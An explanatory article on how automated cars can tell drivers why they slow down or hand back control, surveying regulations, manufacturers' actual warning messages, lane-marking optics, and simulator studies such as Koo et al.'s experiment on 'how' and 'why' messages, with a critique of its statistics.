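# How an automated car can tell its driver the reasons for its actions: methods and human-factors evidence

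## What does it mean for a car to tell its driver why?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey, but none can do so everywhere. The driver often cannot tell why the car slowed down or handed back control. One remedy is a spoken or on-screen message that names the cause in ordinary words, such as "road construction ahead" or "lane markings not visible". Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have built and tested such messages, mostly in driving simulators, to find out whether knowing the reason helps drivers understand the car better, trust it more sensibly and take back control more safely.

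Consider a car that is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while its owner reads e-mail. Ahead, a road crew has shifted the lanes, scraped off the old white lines and not yet painted new ones. The car steers by those lines. Once its cameras lose them, it has to slow down or hand control back to the driver. Its makers could have chosen any of four messages for this moment:

| Version | What the driver gets |
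|---|---|
| Bare alarm | A chime and the words "Take over." |
| How message | "Car is slowing down. Take over." |
| Why message | "Lane markings not visible. Take over." |
| How and why together | "The car is slowing down because the lane markings are not visible. Take over." |

A *how message* names the car's action, and a *why message* names the cause. Koo and colleagues tested this distinction in 2015. All four versions call for the same response, and a driver who looks up sees the same cones whichever one the car plays. The extra words are therefore useful only if they change what the driver does in the next few seconds or expects next time.

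### Who is driving, and for how long

Whether a driver may read e-mail depends on the car's level of automation. These levels are usually defined by the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sets out the role it expects of the driver and of the system at each level. In *Level 2 automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. One example, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation*, is a traffic jam assistant that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control on a crowded freeway. In *Level 3 automation*, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away to read e-mail but must take over on request. Drivers may not know which duty applies to them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi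 and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between SAE's scale and what its audiences, including car users, understand and need.

Every such system has an *operational design domain*, the road, weather and traffic conditions its makers built it for. For the car in the example, that domain includes motorways with visible lines but not the stretch where the crew has removed them. At the edge of the domain, the car issues a *takeover request* (some papers say "request to intervene"), a signal that the driver must resume driving. The *time budget* is the number of seconds from that request until the system stops or reaches its limit.

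The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, sets the timing of takeover requests. When the car detects an unplanned event that requires a handover, such as road construction or missing lane markings, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, it must become more insistent and include a vibration. If the driver still does not react, the car may begin to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

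Ten seconds can be too little warning at high speed. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule permits, a car covers 36 metres a second. The rule requires a sensor range of at least 150 metres at that speed, so a car that only just complies detects the missing lines about four seconds before it reaches them. For the other six seconds it must steer by something else, and a driver who looks up after five seconds may already be among the cones. If the driver never responds and the car holds its speed, it travels 360 metres during the ten seconds and then at least another 160 before it stops, because the rule limits how hard it can brake.

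The manufacturer mostly decides what the driver sees on the display at that point. The United Nations rule requires a picture of hands and a steering wheel but leaves explanatory text optional. The car's data recorder, however, must store the type of cause for every request, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an absent driver or a system failure. An investigator can therefore look up a reason that the driver never received, though only a broad one, since missing lane markings and a load fallen from a truck are both recorded as an "unplanned event".

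### A reason in words

A *semantic descriptor* is a short label in ordinary words for a feature of the scene that matters to driving, such as "lane markings not visible" or "road construction". Makers could instead show drivers other kinds of information, which leave them varying amounts to work out. An alarm alone conveys urgency but leaves the driver to find the cause. A raw sensor view, such as the camera picture or the cloud of points from a laser scanner, shows the whole scene without pointing out that the lane markings are missing. A heat map colours the camera image most strongly where it had the most influence on the software's decision. An engineer might read a highlighted patch of road as trouble with lane detection, but a driver could as easily take it for a pothole.

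The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) similarly separates explanations for the general public, which use simple language or intuitive pictures, from technical ones that show algorithms or sensor data and help experts improve the system. A display can also be simple without using words. In *Exploration of increasing driver's trust in a semi-autonomous vehicle through real-time visualizations* (2021), Koegel, Furet and colleagues designed a graphic that moves faster and more often as the system works harder. As the white lines faded, such a graphic would speed up, giving a watchful driver an early hint that the road was difficult for the car to handle, but not what the difficulty was.

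Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, write the content of an explanation as a set of four elements:

$$I_e = (s, a, f, t)$$

Here *s* is the traffic scenario, *a* the action the car chose, *f* the factor that caused the action, and *t* the time of delivery. On the motorway, *s* is the approach to the roadworks, *a* is slowing down, *f* is the missing lines and *t* is the moment of the request. A how message delivers *a*, a why message delivers *f*, and a bare alarm delivers neither. Timing is part of the explanation because the same words may serve a different purpose at a different *t*. A *trigger cue* is a few words inside the request that name what caused it. A *reason explanation* is a fuller statement, usually given later, of why the system cannot handle that trigger, such as "This car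 steers by painted lines and cannot hold its lane without them."

The explanation must also be *faithful*, meaning that the factor *f* it names caused the system's decision. In this car, the missing paint set off the request, so "road construction" would not be faithful, even though it would sound just as sensible to a driver looking at cones. On later trips, a driver who had read "road construction" would expect trouble at every building site, including those with fresh yellow lines, and would not expect it on a worn country road or under snow.

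### What the driver notices, expects and trusts

Whichever label the makers choose, it can help only by changing something in the driver, and two bodies of theory describe what that might be. One concerns *situation awareness*. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley's standard account, divides it into three levels (unrelated to the levels of automation): perception of the surroundings, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of what comes next. At the roadworks, a driver with all three sees cones and bare asphalt, understands that the car has nothing left to steer by, and expects it to drift or stop within seconds unless somebody steers.

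*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) relates this to three positions a driver can occupy. A driver who both steers and watches is in the control loop, one who only watches is on the loop, and one who does not watch is out of the loop. Level 2 automation keeps the driver on the loop. Level 3 lets the driver go out of the loop, and a takeover request then has to bring the driver back into it.

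Experimenters can measure which of Endsley's levels a driver has reached by freezing the simulation without warning and asking one question for each level. In a training scene by Avetisyan and colleagues, the questions are which road user was in front of the car, what in the scene needed attention, and what would need extra attention or intervention if the scene continued. Each correct answer earns a point, so a perfect score over their six scenes is 18.

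Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the bottlenecks here. A driver's *mental model* is their understanding of how the system works and where it fails, and it eases these limits because a person who already knows the pattern has less to work out on the spot. For example, a driver who believes that the car finds its way by satellite and map will expect it to handle roadworks without trouble, while one who knows that it follows painted lane markings will look up when the first worn line appears.

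Regulators have begun to treat drivers' understanding of automated cars as a safety matter. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems were approved in June 2026. These require clear guidance for users on how the system works and what its limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. A manual can give that guidance before the first trip, and why messages can explain individual limits as they come up on the road.

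The other body of theory concerns trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. A driver may trust the car but not rely on it because there is no time to switch the automation on. *Trust calibration* is the match between how much a driver trusts the system and how reliable it is.

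Trust that exceeds a machine's abilities is called overtrust, and it leads people to misuse the machine. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty automated navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The driver who keeps reading e-mail past the first cones overtrusts the car, while one who switches the system off on a dry motorway with fresh lane markings trusts it too little.

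Lee and See add two finer measures. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. It is poor if a driver's confidence barely drops when the car goes from fresh paint to bare asphalt. *Specificity* is whether the driver trusts the right function at the right time. A driver whose trust is highly specific still trusts the car to keep its distance at the roadworks but doubts its steering, and stops doubting it once the lines return. Lee and See's account of where trust comes from also explains why a reason might matter. People judge a machine by its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it), and trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. Performance is the easiest to observe from the driver's seat. The message "Lane markings not visible" also tells the driver something about the process.

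### Four ways a reason could help

A chime makes the driver who is reading e-mail look up, and "lane markings not visible" also directs the driver's eyes to the road surface. If reasons work by guiding attention, drivers who receive them should find the hazard sooner and answer more of the freeze questions. They should also have a shorter *takeover time*, the seconds from the request to the first control input or to manual driving, depending on the study. Their *takeover quality*, which is how safely and smoothly they control the car afterwards, may improve too. The benefit should be largest for hazards that are hard to see, close to nothing for a stationary truck that fills the windscreen, and absent if the reason arrives after the takeover. Experimenters can test whether the meaning of the words matters by giving one group a simple arrow towards the hazard. If the arrow works as well, the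 words only told drivers where to look.

A reason may instead correct the driver's understanding of the system's limits. That would help little with the takeover in progress but a good deal with later ones, so an experiment has to run over several drives to detect the effect. One useful test is a *silent failure*, in which the system reaches its limit and stops working without issuing a takeover request, so only a driver who expects the limit is ready. If drivers learn from reasons, those who have received them should react sooner to a silent failure on a new stretch of bare asphalt, and perhaps on a snow-covered road they have never encountered before. They should also learn at least as much from an explanation read calmly after the event as from a cue during it. The other account predicts the opposite, so experimenters can use this comparison to distinguish the two.

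Reasons could also raise or lower trust, depending on what they reveal about the car. Sudden braking for something the driver has not noticed looks like a fault. The message "obstacle ahead" shows that the car had good reason to brake, so trust should go up. "Lane markings not visible" reveals a weakness, so trust should go down, at least on badly painted roads. Questionnaires can measure either change. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), participants rate the car from 1 to 7 on competence, predictability, dependability and other traits after each drive. But a higher rating doesn't show that trust better matches the car's reliability. To test that, the experimenter has to vary how reliable the car is and see whether reasons raise trust in the reliable version and lower it in the unreliable one. If trust rises equally in both, the messages have persuaded people to trust the car without helping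 them judge its reliability.

The remaining possibility is that why messages keep drivers feeling responsible. A car that brakes and steers without comment can leave its driver feeling like a passenger, and the message "car is braking" may suggest that the car has the situation under control. "Obstacle ahead" gives the driver something to check and perhaps a decision to make. If this explanation is right, why messages in a Level 2 car should make drivers watch the road more between messages, step in more readily, and assign themselves a larger share of the blame after a near miss.

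At Level 3 this benefit is harder to defend. The FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. A message that made a Level 3 driver feel answerable for the car's steering would make it unclear who is responsible. The driver needs to be ready to take over when the car asks, and a study of Level 2 drivers may reveal little about that readiness.

### Four costs

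At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Take over" lasts less than a second and the why message in the example lasts about two and a half seconds. The combined message takes between five and six seconds, more than half of a ten-second budget, and the car travels about 200 metres in that time. If drivers wait for the end of the message before they act, takeover times should increase with its length, and the harm should be worst when the budget is short. Putting "Take over" first should remove most of the delay. If it does, the word order caused the delay, and the message can still include the reason.

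Workload is a separate problem, because even a short message can come at a bad moment. The driver has to make sense of it while checking mirrors and finding the pedals, with the limited attention and working memory that Endsley describes. One would expect higher scores on workload questionnaires and rougher takeovers in dense traffic. Avetisyan and colleagues use a questionnaire made for driving, which covers attention, visual and auditory demand, time pressure, interference and stress. Such scores are hard to interpret without also measuring the driving, because a driver who is thinking harder about the road, as the designers hoped, may also report a higher load.

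Annoyance builds up more slowly. A driver may welcome a message at the first roadworks but be annoyed by it at the thirtieth, and muting the messages also removes the useful ones. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest alerting human drivers only at certain moments, such as a takeover request, a failed sensor or a marked change in driving conditions. In an experiment, annoyance should appear as approval that falls as messages repeat, which a single simulator session would probably miss.

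False reassurance is the hardest drawback to spot because it looks like success at first, when drivers report that they trust the car and like the messages. A fluent reason suggests that the car has understood the scene, but if the label is wrong, or plausible without being faithful, the added trust is unfounded. True reasons can also mislead. Drivers who have received one at every roadworks for a month may come to take silence as a sign that all is well. They would then react later to a silent failure than drivers who had only ever heard a chime. The teaching account predicts that they would react sooner, so a study that ends with a silent failure that participants are not told to expect can show which effect is stronger.

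## What do cars on the road tell their drivers today?

Almost every automated car that a private buyer can get in late 2026 is Level 2. The best-known systems are General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets. All three are hands-free, so the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. When one of these systems hands control back during a drive, the driver usually first sees an instruction to act, without a reason. The makers give reasons mostly in less urgent messages, such as the one that appears when a driver tries to switch the system on and cannot.

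### Super Cruise: a reason on request

When early owners of the 2018 Cadillac CT6 could not switch on Super Cruise, the car showed them only the word "unavailable". According to General Motors' *Super Cruise Feature Enhancements* (2018), a bulletin for dealers, customers asked for more information, and the company released a free software update. The new messages explain why the system is unavailable or why it needs to return control. The update covered about 1,236 cars in the United States and took 2.6 hours of labour per car because technicians had to reprogram five control modules. The bulletin cites no test of whether the new wording helped owners.

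The takeover demand did not include the new reasons. According to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, an article for service technicians from about 2022, when the car needs help the Super Cruise symbol turns red, a message instructs the driver to take control, a light bar on the steering wheel flashes red, and a chime sounds or the seat vibrates. The driver ends the alarm by gripping the wheel on two of its sensing zones. After the system disengages, the driver has ten seconds to press the Super Cruise button and read the cause. The article's examples are "No Road Information", "Driving in Exit Lane" and "Looking Away from Road for Too Long".

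This arrangement keeps the urgent message short, which avoids the delay that a long spoken reason could cause. But the driver has to know about the button and look at the answer just after taking the wheel, when traffic may need all their attention. A driver who waits for a calmer stretch of road will miss the ten-second window.

The light bar also gives a rough indication of why the system is alerting the driver. According to General Motors' *2018 - 2020 CT6 Super Cruise (RPO UKL) Diagnostic Tips* (2020), the bar flashes green before it flashes red if the driver-facing camera detects that the driver is inattentive. If the problem is the road or the traffic, the bar goes from solid green straight to red. A driver who has learned the pattern can therefore tell the two apart without reading anything.

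Drivers can easily see some of the road causes in that bulletin, such as snow, puddles or missing lane markings, but not others. Super Cruise hands back control half a kilometre before the freeway ends or splits, and after more than a kilometre in a tunnel. At 105 km/h, a car covers half a kilometre in 17 seconds, and an attentive driver may see nothing wrong with the road during that time. Giving the reason is most useful in such places, because the driver can't find it by looking harder at the road.

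A displayed reason can also mislead the owner about the cause of a problem. General Motors' *Super Cruise Unavailable* (2025) describes cars that displayed the message "super cruise unavailable- no road information". A radio fault switched off the car's Wi-Fi hotspot when the data plan expired, so the map module could not fetch updates. The message may have been accurate about the map, but most drivers would conclude that nobody had mapped that road.

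The same fault can also produce different messages. General Motors' *Super Cruise Unavailable Message* (2025) describes cars whose driver-facing camera cannot get a clear view of the face, sometimes because the camera is not fully clipped into the steering column. Some of these cars also display "Can't See Face Clearly", but more often the owner sees only "Super Cruise Unavailable". Another General Motors bulletin (2025) concerns cars in which Super Cruise disengages beside merging lanes, in some cases at places where it used to work. These drivers get an instruction to take the wheel. The company's engineers were still looking for the cause when it issued the bulletin.

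### Ford and Tesla: reasons for the camera, few for the road

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), a set of slides Ford gave the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how BlueCruise warns the driver. The strongest warning is a red "Resume Control" message with a sound. It appears when the driver has ignored earlier warnings for a while, or when the system meets a situation it cannot handle and the driver has eyes off the road or hands off the wheel. If the driver is already watching the road and holding the wheel in that situation, BlueCruise just cancels. The "Resume Control" message therefore does not tell drivers whether it appeared because a lane line vanished or because they looked at a phone for too long.

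Ford is more specific about the car's own sensors. "Front Camera Low Visibility Clean Screen" gives a cause and a remedy, and "Driver-Facing Camera Cannot Detect Face See Manual" gives at least a cause. But another message covers both a system fault and a lockout that follows when the driver has let the car reach its emergency slowdown more than once. Ford's support page lists conditions that make BlueCruise stop, including lanes that are too wide or too narrow, roadworks, bad weather, glare, and a road without at least one detectable lane marking. In the car, conditions such as weather may produce only "BlueCruise Not Available".

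Tesla follows a similar pattern. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, a car that can no longer steer chimes and shows the message "Take over immediately". Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts* lists dozens of lesser alerts. "Autosteer temporarily unavailable" may mean missing or faded lane markers, a winding road, fog, extreme cold or headlight glare, and it also appears after the driver has exceeded the system's speed limit. The manual lists these causes, but the alert doesn't. "Camera blocked or blinded" does identify the problem, and it includes advice to clean the camera or wait.

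Tesla has moved in the same direction as General Motors on warnings about camera problems. Not a Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, from a site for Tesla enthusiasts, reports that a generic "degraded" warning used to repeat in rain or snow, with sounds that distracted drivers more than they helped. The new warning shows which camera has limited visibility.

Teslas also give a kind of visual explanation during normal driving. The display shows surrounding road users and highlights those the software is currently responding to, so if the car slows down, the driver can look for the highlighted vehicle. The manual warns that the display may omit things the software takes into account.

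The table sorts a selection of messages by the cause they name.

| Message | Maker | Cause named |
|---|---|---|
| "Driving in Exit Lane" | General Motors | Road layout |
| "No Road Information" | General Motors | Map |
| "Looking Away from Road for Too Long" | General Motors | Driver |
| "Can't See Face Clearly" | General Motors | Driver-facing camera |
| "Front Camera Low Visibility Clean Screen" | Ford | Front camera |
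| "Camera blocked or blinded" | Tesla | Outside cameras |
| "Autosteer speed limit exceeded" | Tesla | Speed |
| "Take Control" | General Motors | None |
| "Resume Control" | Ford | None |
| "Take over immediately" | Tesla | None |
| "Autosteer temporarily unavailable" | Tesla | None |
| "BlueCruise Not Available" | Ford | None |

Messages that only demand action appear when the driver has seconds to respond, and most messages that name a cause are about a system that is already off. The closest message to "road construction ahead" is a "caution construction reported" warning, which an owner, jarethsun, mentions in *Supercruise:I80 in Sacramento has been turned off for 2+ years* on the forum of OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service. According to the post, the warning appeared while Super Cruise kept steering through roadworks.

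### Mercedes and the blurred edge of Level 2

MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes-Benz launched in the United States in late 2026, steers, brakes and changes lanes from one address to another, in cities as well as on highways. The review *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) calls it a "Level 2++" system and praises the way drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations. Mercedes calls it "advanced Level 2". Kelley Blue Book's *Mercedes Unveils Partial Self-Driving on City Streets* notes that SAE's official scale has no such grade. Under either label, the driver must watch the road at all times.

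Accounts differ on whether drivers can let go of the wheel while using the Mercedes system. J.D. Power describes a hands-on system that deactivates if the driver lets go. According to EVMagz, which reported the plans for Germany, Mercedes allows drivers to take their hands off briefly. The two may be describing different versions, but a buyer who read both would not know what to expect.

Mercedes's service bulletins for the CLA, the model shown in its first pictures of the new system, give the wording of more general warnings. One is "Driver Assistance System Functions Limited Please Drive with Caution See Operator's Manual", which Mercedes-Benz (2026) traced in some cars to implausible data from the unit behind the central screen. Mercedes-Benz's *"Driver Assistance Systems Unavailable" OR Multiple Driver Assist Warnings in Instrument Cluster* (2026) describes another message, "driver assistance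 systems unavailable", as normal if it clears within a few seconds, and attributes it to system limits and the surroundings. These warnings apply to the car's assistance functions as a whole, so a driver cannot tell whether rain, glare or a software fault caused them.

### Why poor lines and roadworks defeat the cameras

All of these makers list lane markings, weather or glare among the things that stop their systems, and the reason is mostly optical. A camera finds a painted line by how much brighter it is than the road beside it. The relevant quantity is *luminance*, the light that a surface sends towards the camera, in candelas per square metre. The contrast of a line is

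$$C = \frac{L_m - L_r}{L_r + L_g}$$

where $L_m$ is the luminance of the marking, $L_r$ that of the road, and $L_g$ the luminance of any glare that lies over both.

Worn paint or pale pavement can greatly reduce the contrast between a lane line and the road. Assume bright daylight of 50,000 lux, matte surfaces, and no glare. A matte surface's luminance is the light falling on it times the share it reflects, divided by π. Fresh white paint that reflects 60% of the light has a luminance of about 9,500 cd/m², and dark asphalt that reflects 10% has about 1,600 cd/m². The line is therefore six times as bright as the road, which is a contrast of 5. If wear reduces the paint's reflectance to 20%, the contrast drops to 1. Fresh paint on pale concrete that reflects 30% also has a contrast of 1. Cloud alone doesn't change the contrast in this model, because it darkens the paint and the road in the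 same proportion.

Glare reduces the contrast between lane markings and the road. Suppose a low sun reflecting off a wet surface adds 10,000 candelas per square metre to the luminance of both the paint and the road. The contrast of the fresh line falls from 5 to about 0.7, lower than that of the worn line on a dry day. The contrast of the worn line falls to 0.14, which makes it barely visible. This is why a car can follow the lines on a stretch of motorway at noon and lose them later that day when the sun is low, even though the paint hasn't changed.

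At night, glass beads in the paint reflect part of the headlamp light back towards the car. The US federal manual on road markings generally calls for highway agencies to keep the reflection from dry lines at or above 50 millicandelas per square metre for each lux of headlamp light, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. A line that meets this standard can still disappear in heavy rain, because a film of water over the beads reflects much of the light forwards.

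High contrast does not guarantee that the camera will find the lane either, because it can pick up the wrong edge. General Motors' 2020 diagnostic tips list heavy tar stripping, the dark seams left by road repairs, as one reason a car may wander in its lane. They also mention sunlight striking the camera as the car comes out from under a bridge. Because the camera has adjusted to the shade, the image is briefly overexposed, and the paint and the road both turn white.

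Roadworks combine several of these problems. Crews scrape off old lines, leaving pale scars that can resemble paint, and the temporary lanes may be narrow or may split. Super Cruise also relies on a detailed map as well as on cameras, and it disengages where the road differs from the map. Chevrolet's *Troubleshooting issues with Super Cruise* states that the system cannot steer around barriers or cones, and GMC's *Super Cruise* advises drivers not to use it in construction zones.

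Yet the owner near Sacramento reported that Super Cruise worked on Highway 50 even where roadworks had moved traffic into the oncoming lanes, while on Interstate 80, which had no roadworks, the car showed "no road information" for more than two years. A single post proves little, but it fits the way the system works. The car can cope with rerouted lanes if it has an up-to-date map, but Super Cruise will not start without a map, even on a perfect road. The system also still depends on lane markings as it spreads to more roads. General Motors' *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* describes its extension to secondary roads, provided that they have clearly visible lane markings.

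The optics also limit the reasons a car can give. Worn paint, glare and snow all leave the lane-finding software without a usable line, which is enough for the car to display "Lane markings not visible". To display "road construction" or "sun glare", the car needs another detector or a map entry that identifies the cause.

### Few Level 3 cars, and little text in them

Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away from the road, remain rare. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021, Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW offered a Level 3 option on the 7 Series there from 2024. In the United States, Drive Pilot was for some time the only legal Level 3 system, and Kelley Blue Book noted that Mercedes could sell it only in Nevada and parts of California. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class introduced in early 2026 and has focused on MB.Drive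 Assist Pro. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ.

The United Nations rule for Level 3 lane keeping leaves explanatory text to the maker, so a driver who looks up from an e-mail is not entitled to a reason for what has happened. Super Cruise drivers can press a button and read why the system disengaged, even though they should have been watching the road and so should need the explanation far less.

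### What the rules ask for

No rule described so far requires a takeover request to include its cause. The United Nations regulates Level 2 assistance separately, in Regulation No. 171. The United States applies neither that regulation nor the Level 3 rule, so General Motors, Ford and Tesla largely choose their own wording for American drivers.

American makers have official but voluntary advice. *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018), a design handbook for engineers written for NHTSA, covers how a system should hand control back, how drivers build and keep an accurate mental model, how complex a message may be, and how annoying a warning sounds. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not yet studied current driving automation extensively, so they drew partly on what was known about automation in other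 fields.

The June 2026 global rules for fully automated driving come closer to addressing explanations for drivers because they require clear user guidance, but general guidance on limits does not give the reason for a particular handover. Ford's support page already lists limits such as narrow lanes, roadworks and glare, yet an owner may still see only "Resume Control" when the lane markings end.

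## Should the message name the action, the reason or both?

Ford's "Resume Control" message includes neither the car's action nor the reason for it. Engineers who wanted to add a few words would have to choose between a "how" message, which gives the action, a "why" message, which gives the reason, and a combination of the two. Research on this choice usually starts from a Stanford University experiment described in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, published online in 2014 and in print in 2015).

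### Sixty-four students and an automatic brake

Koo and colleagues, with support from Nissan, recruited 64 students aged 18 to 27, half of them women. Each student sat in a cut-down Ford Mustang facing three large screens and drove a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and a highway. The students steered and kept to the speed limits themselves. The car braked by itself only when something unexpected appeared, such as debris or a jaywalker. In three of the four groups, a voice spoke about a second before it braked.

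Four groups of sixteen students each heard something different. One heard the how message "Car is braking", another heard the why message "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard only the sound of the brakes. This two-by-two design can show whether naming the action has an effect, whether naming the reason does, and whether the two *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

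After the drive, the students rated from 1 to 10 how well adjectives described the car and their own feelings. Koo and colleagues combined "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" into an index of machine acceptance, and "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" into an index of feelings. The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and instances of the car straying over the edge of the road.

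Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, accepted the car more than the rest did. Their acceptance scores, summed over four adjectives, averaged 24.32 against 21.35, or about 6.1 against 5.3 per adjective on the ten-point scale. Students reportedly felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both the action and the reason.

However, students who heard the combined message drove best. They left the road an average of 1.06 times each, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking", with sixteen drivers in each group. Koo and colleagues therefore recommend the combined message for safety-critical moments and the why message alone at other times. They warn designers that the version drivers like best may not be the safest.

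According to the paper's abstract, the why message led to better driving, but that is in comparison with the how message. Among students who did not hear the car's action, hearing the reason ("Obstacle ahead") made no difference to excursions compared with hearing no message.

### Does a how message make the driver passive?

Koo and colleagues attribute the poor result of the how message to *locus of control*, which is people's sense of whether they or outside forces determine what happens. A driver who believes the car is dealing with the problem also becomes passive about the steering, which the car never took over, and drifts off the road.

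The paper also offers a second explanation. A driver who hears "Car is braking" knows what is about to happen but not why, and so lacks the comprehension that Endsley describes. Such a driver may be puzzled rather than passive, and may drift because they are looking for the cause.

Passive drivers should make several kinds of mistakes throughout the drive, including missing stop signs, while puzzled drivers should stray mainly in the seconds after a message. Koo and colleagues report total excursions without saying when they happened, and they did not track the students' eyes or ask how responsible they felt. Their results give some evidence against passivity, because the groups did not differ in missed stop signs, traffic light violations or speeding. Passivity also does not easily explain why the students who heard the combined message strayed least. That message contains the same words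 as the how message, "Car is braking", so adding the reason would have to cancel their harm completely.

### Errors and doubts in the figures

Only one of the six driving measures differed between the groups. If the messages had no effect, six independent measures would still produce at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold about one time in four. The statistic for excursions, F(1,60) = 6.92, corresponds to a probability of about 0.011, although the paper prints "p < 0.01". A standard correction for six measures raises this to about 0.065, above the threshold.

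The gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is nonetheless large. A direct comparison of those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.001, which remains significant after the same correction. But it compares the worst group with the best, and those groups can be identified only after seeing the results. The finding that a how message alone goes with worse steering is worth testing again with more drivers, but for now it is weak support for a design rule.

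The result for feelings has a larger misprint. The paper gives F(1,60) = 5.90 with p < 0.001, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.018. A p below 0.001 would need an F of about 12 or more.

It is also unclear whether a higher score on that scale means better or worse feelings. Koo and colleagues state that they reversed the scores so that higher means better. Yet they describe the combined message, which averaged 15.57, as the one that left students feeling worst, and the better-liked version's 11.75 as the most positive score. The likeliest explanation is that the printed averages are the raw sums for anxiety, annoyance and frustration, so the description is right and the stated scoring is wrong. If the scores were in fact reversed, students felt best with the combined message, and comfort and safety no longer conflict. Even on the likelier reading, comparing the two averages directly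 gives only weak evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.08, assuming sixteen students in each group).

The paper also reports that drivers "preferred" the why message, but no student heard more than one version, so the evidence is a difference in ratings between separate groups of students.

Later accounts of the experiment leave out some of these uncertainties. Avetisyan and colleagues write that the combined message produced the greatest workload, which Koo and colleagues supposed but did not measure. They also write that drivers who heard the how message tried to take control back from the car, whereas the original paper describes drivers who did too little. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants that speak unprompted, still treats it as established that giving reasons improves understanding and trust more than describing the action does. The Stanford questionnaire measured neither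 directly, and only one of its adjectives, "reliable", comes close to trust.

Two other works give some support for naming the reason. Koo's doctoral dissertation (2014), *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, covers four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads with a visual display instead of a voice. Drivers found the reason more salient than the action, and too much information overwhelmed them. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 studies published up to April 2024, also concludes that explaining the car's reasoning works better than describing its actions. The review inherits the weaknesses of the studies it includes, but it at least shows that the pattern is not confined to one laboratory.

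### More detail at a construction site

A takeover request already contains an instruction, so its designers must decide whether to add the reason and how much further detail to give. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) began *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* by reviewing 32 earlier papers, and found no common practice. About a third of the designs only announced that a takeover was necessary, another third added the reason, and eight gave more detail than that.

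They then tested four levels of detail on 225 people, who each watched a one-minute video on their own computer. The video showed an automated car on a highway slowing from 60 to 30 miles per hour as it approached a construction site. The takeover request appeared after 50 seconds, leaving 11 seconds to take in the scene. Viewers, who could not take over the car, rated the system and answered four questions from memory: how many people were at the site, what the speed limit there was, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle in front was.

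Half of the versions used a display with a warning sound, and the other half added speech. Another group received no warning, as in a silent failure. Each of the nine groups had 25 people. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of four.

| Version | What it added | Display only | Display and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Nothing | 1.72 | – |
| Abstract | The demand to take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
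| Less abstract | The reason, "Roadwork ahead" | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Less specific | Distance, speed limit and other vehicles | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Specific | Highlights on relevant objects in the road scene | 1.72 | 1.84 |

Groups that received a warning gave clearly higher ratings than the group that received none. Their average agreement that the car had warned them sufficiently was between 3.64 and 4.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.36 for the group without a warning. But the eight warning versions did not differ significantly from one another on ratings of this kind. Among the versions whose usability scores differed reliably from no warning, the plainest display scored highest. It showed only a takeover request and a countdown.

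This experiment's closest test of the why message was adding "Roadwork ahead" to the demand. With the reason added, the memory score stayed at 1.16 for people who only read the message and rose from 1.12 to 1.20 for those who also heard it. Both abstract versions scored lower than no warning, though the differences could be chance. People with nothing to read may have spent the eleven seconds looking at the road.

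Scores were higher with longer messages, partly because the less specific and specific versions included the speed limit, which was also the subject of one of the four questions. When the display gave only the reason, 2 of 25 people recalled the limit, compared with 16 of 25 with the less specific display. The people who recalled it may have remembered the display without being any more aware of the traffic.

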